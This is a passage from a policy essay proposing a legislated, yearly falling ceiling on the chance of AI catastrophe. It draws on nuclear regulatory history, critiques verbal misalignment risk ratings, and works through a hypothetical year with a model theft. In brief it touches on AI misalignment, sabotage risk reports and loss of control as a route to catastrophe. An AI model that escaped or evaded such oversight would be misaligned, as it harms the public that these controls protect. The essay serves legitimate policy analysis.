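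Still, regulators can tighten a rule on a schedule if it limits something they can measure. They could require a filter to miss no more than one in 1,000 dangerous requests in the first year and halve that figure annually. By the tenth year the limit would be about one in 500,000, and by the 3/n rule about 1.5 million trials without a miss would confirm that the filter met it. The total risk might not fall nearly as fast, because someone who steals the model can run it without the filter.

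The falling ceiling would not have kept the total on schedule either, because officials could not have verified it after the first few years, so most of what seems lost here was never available. The ceiling does provide a standing reason to ask for more protection. A legislature that wrote it into law would be on record that this year's protections are not good enough for the next decade, and a company could not cite last year's pass as a reason to pass again.

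### What "low" means

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, two versions of the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. The company kept its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment at "low", and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed.

Ratings of this kind began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), and Anthropic has issued them regularly since.

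| Date | Models | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | Low |
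| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Low |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | Low |

The table shows that the risk rose in just over a year, but not whether it doubled or grew a hundredfold. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledged that the risk rose in April while the main rating stayed the same. In June, the summary of the report on Mythos 5 gave the risk as "low" while a later section gave it as "very low", and Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary. Seven weeks later, the company actually changed its rating to "low". A reader who saw only the two summaries could not have distinguished the error from the real change.

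Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for the August change. Anthropic later explained that the new rating reflected greater uncertainty after those incidents. A rating can rise from "very low" to "low" because the risk has grown or because people know less about it than they thought, and these call for different responses. A figure with a range would distinguish the two cases. Comparing companies is even harder, because if a competitor called its own risk "moderate", the public could not tell whether its model was more dangerous or its staff were more candid.

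Anthropic can reasonably argue that a figure such as 0.03% would suggest knowledge the company doesn't have, and that a vague word may be more honest. Outsiders can also criticize a verbal rating. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company's February report did not adequately support a rating of "very low" for automated research. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the August rating for misalignment. Anthropic had the right to veto that review's publication but made no redactions.

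Such reviews can find flaws in the reasoning, but a rating in words can hide how much people disagree. NASA's managers put the chance of a main engine failure ending a mission at one in 100,000. Engineers at the company that built the engines put it at one in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at one in 300, and an independent consultant at one or two in 100. If they had all been asked for a word instead, most of them might have answered "low", which would have hidden the disagreement.

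The managers' figure for the risk of losing a shuttle was worthless as an estimate, but people could challenge it because it was a number. Feynman pointed out that it implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The shuttles eventually flew 135 times, and two were lost. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

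Events may never test an estimate of AI catastrophe in this way, but numbers can reveal a disagreement before anything happens. A company's staff and its outside reviewers might both be willing to call the risk "low". If the staff put it at one in 10,000 and the reviewers at one in 50, legislators would know that somebody was badly wrong, even if they could not tell who.

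## Using the number to judge the rules

A number too uncertain for judging a developer may still be useful for judging the rules that developers must follow. American nuclear regulators settled on this arrangement between 1975 and 1990. A reactor's owner must satisfy the rules, and the NRC uses numerical goals to assess whether the rules are strict enough.

### How the United States got a number

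The Reactor Safety Study began during the dispute over emergency cooling in the early 1970s, when Senator John Pastore wrote to the AEC asking for a probabilistic evaluation of reactor safety. The AEC's first attempt did not contain one, so in the summer of 1972 it started again under Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT. Rasmussen's team analyzed two plants, Surry and Peach Bottom. They traced the failures that could melt each core, estimated how many people the escaping radioactivity would harm, and compared the result with more familiar dangers. They estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year.

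In 1978, a review group called the Lewis Committee praised the method but found that the team had greatly understated its margins of error. The reasons included sparse data and the inability to quantify common-cause failures, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General. The NRC accepted the criticism and told its staff not to use the results uncritically. The method regained its standing after the Three Mile Island accident, which involved the kind of small leak the study had warned about, although nobody had confirmed the study's totals.

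In May 1979, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to adopt numerical goals. According to the NRC's history of the subject, the committee accepted that engineering judgment would often be the main or only basis for a decision, but thought that goals could serve as yardsticks for that judgment. Its 1980 trial proposal set an upper limit and a lower goal for each risk. For delayed cancer deaths, the upper limit was ten for every ten billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. This was the low end of the estimate for coal, which was that pollution from a plant generating the same amount would kill 10 to 200 people.

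The NRC held two workshops, published draft goals in 1982 and tested a revised version for two years starting in 1983. During the trial, officials could not use the goals to license a plant, and a plant's opponents could not argue about them in the agency's hearings.

### One-tenth of one percent

The final policy statement of August 1986 starts with two goals in words. A nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health. The risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks. Two numerical objectives then gauge whether plants achieve this:

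- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

An American's yearly chance of dying was then about five in 10,000 from accidents and two in 1,000 from cancer. Taking 0.1% of each gives five in ten million and two in a million, which some reactor designers still use.

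The comparison justifies the numbers in terms that a plant's neighbors can understand. The commissioners thought people would not be especially concerned about such a small addition to the risks they already faced. They did not claim that anything above 0.1% would be significant.

The objectives also omit some risks. In the trial version, the NRC excluded sabotage because it had no basis for measuring the risk. It never set a goal for land contamination, although its staff later cited Chernobyl as evidence of how much a society can lose from it. The commissioners declined to issue a revised policy in 2001. After Fukushima, they chose to update the agency's cost-benefit guidance instead of exploring a new goal for property damage.

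### The decision of 1990

The NRC still had to decide how to use the goals. In 1987, the advisory committee proposed that the staff use them to judge regulations rather than particular plants, and keep estimating the risk at a sample of plants as a check. In February 1989, the committee said more exactly that the regulations are adequate if the plants licensed under them, "as a class", meet the safety goals.

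On June 15, 1990, the commissioners adopted much of this. The assessments they had seen suggested that plants did better than the health objectives required, which might mean that some regulations were stricter than necessary. But the uncertainties were still so large that numerical objectives "should not be used as licensing standards or requirements". The commissioners told the staff to check future regulatory initiatives against the goals and document each comparison. Where nobody could calculate a rule's effect, the staff could rely on reasoned judgment.

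According to a 1984 NRC reference document, estimates of how often earthquakes, fires and floods would cause core melts could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 30 in either direction. If a plant's estimate was one in 10,000 per year and the error was a factor of 30, the true figure could be as high as one in 333 or as low as one in 300,000. Neither the owner nor an inspector could have proved whether the plant met a limit of one in 10,000.

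Judging a whole class of plants is easier because some errors cancel. If analysts overestimate the risk at half the plants and underestimate it at the other half, the average may be about right. But if every assessment leaves out the same kind of accident, averaging over more plants does not remove the error. The 1990 arrangement made the number less dangerous to rely on, because nobody would gain or lose a license over it, but the number could still be wrong.

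Even this indirect use caused problems. The 1986 statement had also suggested a guideline that the chance of a "large release" of radioactivity should be less than one in a million per reactor-year. The staff spent years trying to define "large release". In 1993, they concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent, and the commissioners let them stop.

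In an April 1997 letter, reproduced in *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Callan, 1998), the advisory committee observed that owners can design and run plants in many ways within the same rules, so some plants were probably above the goals and others below. It suggested that a numerical level of acceptable risk might eventually replace "adequate protection", the legal standard for licensing, which a plant ordinarily meets by complying with the regulations. The NRC has not made that change, and its 1986 policy statement is still in effect.

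### Risk estimates beside layers and margins

The goals affect plant owners mainly through the NRC's decisions about new requirements. To require more of an existing plant than adequate protection, the agency must show that the improvement would substantially increase safety and justify its cost. Since 1995, the staff have screened such proposals by how much they would reduce the frequency of core damage. A reduction of 10^-4 per reactor-year or more clearly counts as substantial. The staff also pay closer attention if the containment has more than a one in ten chance of failing early in a core-damage accident. This screening also limits what the NRC can require, since a proposal to make a safe plant slightly safer may not pass.

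Owners can also use risk estimates to support requests for changes, such as testing a pump less often. Under guidance from the late 1990s, an owner should propose only changes that reduce the risk or leave it the same if the plant's estimated core damage frequency is above 10^-4 per year. The same applies if the estimated frequency of a large release before the neighbors can evacuate is above 10^-5 per year. Even when the estimates are low, the owner must preserve defense in depth and adequate safety margins.

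A dispute over the AP600, a Westinghouse reactor design, shows how officials weigh the two kinds of evidence. In 1997, the NRC's staff wanted a spray system inside the containment to remove radioactive particles from the air after a severe accident. Westinghouse replied that its design already met the safety goals, and the advisory committee thought this might well be true. The committee wrote that if analysts could quantify every uncertainty, they could tell fairly easily whether the plant had enough defense in depth by comparing it with the numerical goals. But they had not quantified much of the uncertainty, so the committee supported adding a system like the one the staff wanted.

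Annual averages can also hide short periods of high risk. The committee described a plant whose core damage frequency rises to one in 100 per year for a single day. That day adds about 2.7 × 10^-5 to the year's risk, more than a quarter of the 10^-4 benchmark. The committee wanted separate guidance for such periods. Such guidance might be equally useful for an AI developer's riskiest tests.

### What Part 53 did with the number

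An early draft of Part 53, the newest American reactor rules, would have written the health objectives into the regulations and applied them to each plant. Internal NRC edits cited the 1990 decision and struck out that provision because it would have codified "specific cumulative risk numbers". Utility Dive reported that the version proposed in October 2024 no longer required the objectives.

The agency published the final rule on March 30, 2026. Its section on risk, eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, requires each applicant to use "comprehensive risk metrics" and meet associated objectives that the NRC finds acceptable, but does not set a value for them. NRC (2026) explains in its response to public comments that the 1986 health objectives are one acceptable choice and that applicants may propose others. The usual substitute, core damage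 frequency, may not suit a molten salt reactor, for which "core damage" is hard to define. An applicant may also replace a full probabilistic risk assessment with another systematic evaluation, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*.

One commenter had called the requirement a "back-door" return of the health objectives, while another had wanted the objectives in the rule to protect public health. Others thought it unrealistic to expect a company to invent a risk metric during a single application, since the NRC had taken years to develop its own. Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticizes the final rule for still not clearly defining "safe enough". The NRC holds that no single requirement determines what is safe enough.

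Part 53 thus applies risk objectives to individual plants, but lets each applicant propose its own. This flexibility makes sense for unfamiliar reactors, but makes it harder for outsiders to compare plants or add up their risks. AI already has this problem because developers choose their own thresholds. An AI regulator would do better to copy the older part of the American system, which sets a public goal that no company can adjust.

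### Fixing the calculation by law

Dutch planners kept a binding number by prescribing how to calculate it. The ASSURANCE teams had disagreed widely about where the one-in-a-million risk line lay around a single ammonia plant. Dutch regulations later required the use of one program, SAFETI-NL, and a manual that specifies which accidents to include and how often to assume they happen. For example, the assumed chance that a pressurized storage tank releases its whole contents at once is one in two million per year. Two consultants who describe the same plant correctly should now draw nearly the same line, and a planner can rerun the program to check their work.

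The planner verifies the result of the official calculation, which may differ from the true risk. If the manual's figure for tanks is ten times too low, homes all over the country may be too close to tanks, and no inspector at a single site would notice. But the error is in a public table, where critics can find it and officials can correct it for every later decision. Under the fixed method, firms also have little reason to adopt a safety measure that the program doesn't model, because the measure won't change the calculated risk.

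This approach suits tanks and pipes, which change slowly and have failure records. AI regulators don't have comparable records for filling in a table of accident frequencies. They could still prescribe parts of the calculation, such as which threats every assessment must cover and how to combine conflicting expert estimates.

### Requiring confidence

British specialists in software safety have suggested a companion to ALARP called ACARP, "as confident as reasonably practicable". Besides reducing the risk, as ALARP requires, an operator would have to keep reducing doubt about the risk until further evidence was no longer worth its cost.

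Reducing doubt can matter more than improving the system. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a shutdown system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and assumes that if this is wrong, the system always fails. The chance of failure on a given demand is then at most

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1.1%.

If the doubt stays at 1%, making the system ten times as reliable reduces the bound only to about 1.0%. Halving the doubt instead reduces it to 0.6%.

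An AI regulator could make this duty checkable by requiring specific steps to reduce doubt. An inspector can confirm that a developer let an outside team repeat its tests, or ran the experiment its critics thought most likely to prove it wrong, though not that anyone was 99% sure. Developers would also have less reason to avoid bad news, because a test would satisfy the duty whether or not it revealed a danger. But a developer could be very confident that its model was dangerous, so a confidence requirement needs other rules alongside it.

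### Two levels for AI

An AI version of the American arrangement could have three parts:

- The legislature sets a public ceiling on the yearly chance of catastrophe from all developers together. The ceiling binds the regulator.
- The regulator writes deterministic and process requirements, which bind the developers. Inspectors check these without estimating any probabilities.
- On set occasions, the regulator must compare the requirements with the ceiling and tighten them if they fall short.

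The occasions might be each yearly drop in the ceiling, a new estimate above it, a serious incident, and a model whose test results exceed those assumed in earlier estimates. An independent panel would publish the estimates, including any dissent. If the estimates exceeded the ceiling, the regulator would have 90 days to tighten the requirements, restrict the training or use of models, or tell the legislature in writing that the risk was too high.

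The regulator would compare the ceiling with the best available risk estimates, much as the NRC's staff compare proposed rules with the 1986 goals. Nobody would have to verify that the true risk was below the ceiling. The legislature could also explain its number by comparing it with a familiar danger, as the NRC did and as Stuart Russell did with asteroids. The NRC left sabotage out of its goals, but an AI ceiling would have to include deliberate attacks because misuse is one of the main dangers.

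### One year under the ceiling

For example, the ceiling that starts at 0.5% and halves annually drops from 0.25% to 0.125% in its third year. Six months beforehand, three teams might estimate that year's risk, if the rules stay as they are, at 0.04%, 0.1% and 0.4%.

The ordinary average is 0.18%, which is too high. The geometric mean is about 0.117%, which would pass. The law therefore has to name the method before anyone sees the estimates. Suppose it names the ordinary average, which gives more weight to the most worried team. The panel then averages the teams' figures for each route to catastrophe:

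| Route | Under the old rules | With a new rule on theft |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model | 0.10% | 0.04% |
| Misuse through a developer's own service | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Loss of control | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Total | 0.18% | 0.12% |

Theft makes up more than half of the total, so the regulator starts there. It requires developers to keep the parameters of their most capable models on isolated computers and to have two people approve every transfer. The teams expect this to bring the total down to 0.12%, just under the ceiling. Inspectors then check the computers and transfer logs, and developers don't have to defend a probability.

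The rule must take effect by January 1, so the regulator has to write it before the ceiling drops. If the rule started in July, half the year would pass at a yearly rate of 0.18% and half at 0.12%, for a total of 0.15%.

Now suppose the rule starts on time, but at the end of August a thief copies a model from one of the isolated computers. The police recover the copy before anyone uses it. The panel raises its estimate for theft to 0.16% a year, which brings the total to 0.24% a year. The weakness had probably been there since January, so eight months at 0.24% a year would already have used up 0.16%, more than the allowance for the whole year.

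The regulator cannot undo those months. It can order developers to close the gap, restrict the affected models until they do, and report that the risk exceeded the ceiling. If every developer followed the rules, none has to pay a fine. The law treats the theft as evidence about the rules, so the regulator must revise them without waiting for a catastrophe.

In the fourth year, the ceiling drops below the floor on estimated risk, which doubts about the risk model set in the earlier example. The regulator could then no longer honestly report that any rules met the ceiling. The legislature would have to decide in public whether to halt the most dangerous work or accept a higher risk than it had promised.

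### Why AI is a harder case

The American arrangement relies on a class of similar plants. Most American reactors use one of two basic designs and run for decades, so a study of five plants provides some information about the others. Advanced AI has no comparable class, since it has few developers and their models change quickly. An average across developers could also look acceptable even if one of them were very dangerous. This is a bigger problem for AI because one developer might endanger everyone, while a reactor whose risk exceeds the safety goals mainly endangers its own region.

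Capping the total rather than the average solves part of this problem. The regulator could also ask how dangerous a model could be and still satisfy every requirement. The advisory committee reasoned similarly in 1997, when it pointed out that the riskiest licensed plant shows how much risk "adequate protection" allows. For AI, testers could look for a model that passes every inspection but still seems unacceptably dangerous. Finding one would show that the rules were too weak, even if nobody could calculate its exact risk.

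Estimates would also lag behind the models. Rasmussen's team took about three years to study two reactors. In 1988, the NRC asked every plant to examine its vulnerability to severe accidents, and most had finished by 1995. At that pace, a thorough estimate of an AI model's risk might describe a model that nobody uses anymore. The panel could instead assess the rules against a hypothetical model somewhat more capable than any in existence. This assessment would be less accurate but ready in time. The regulator could also refuse to permit any model more capable than the hypothetical one until the panel had updated its assessment, although companies would then press the panel to hurry.

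The regulator might ignore the number. In 1997, the NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, noted that several operating reactors did not meet the 10^-4 benchmark for core damage according to their own studies. This did not by itself put a plant in violation, because the benchmark was not a licensing requirement. The advisory committee had understood in 1989 that the staff saw the safety goals as something to aim for but not necessarily reach. An AI law could give its ceiling more force by setting deadlines. A court can check whether the regulator published its comparison on time and responded to an estimate above the ceiling, even though it cannot measure the chance of catastrophe.

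Officials could also misuse the number by taking a low estimate too seriously. In American nuclear regulation, evidence that a plant is already very safe can count against a new requirement. AI companies would have good reason to fund low estimates and use them to oppose new requirements too. To prevent this, the law could require stricter rules after a high estimate without allowing looser ones after a low estimate. Useless rules might then accumulate, as Fingleton complains they have in British nuclear regulation. Developers would therefore need another way to get rid of them, such as showing by direct testing that a cheaper safeguard stops the same attacks.
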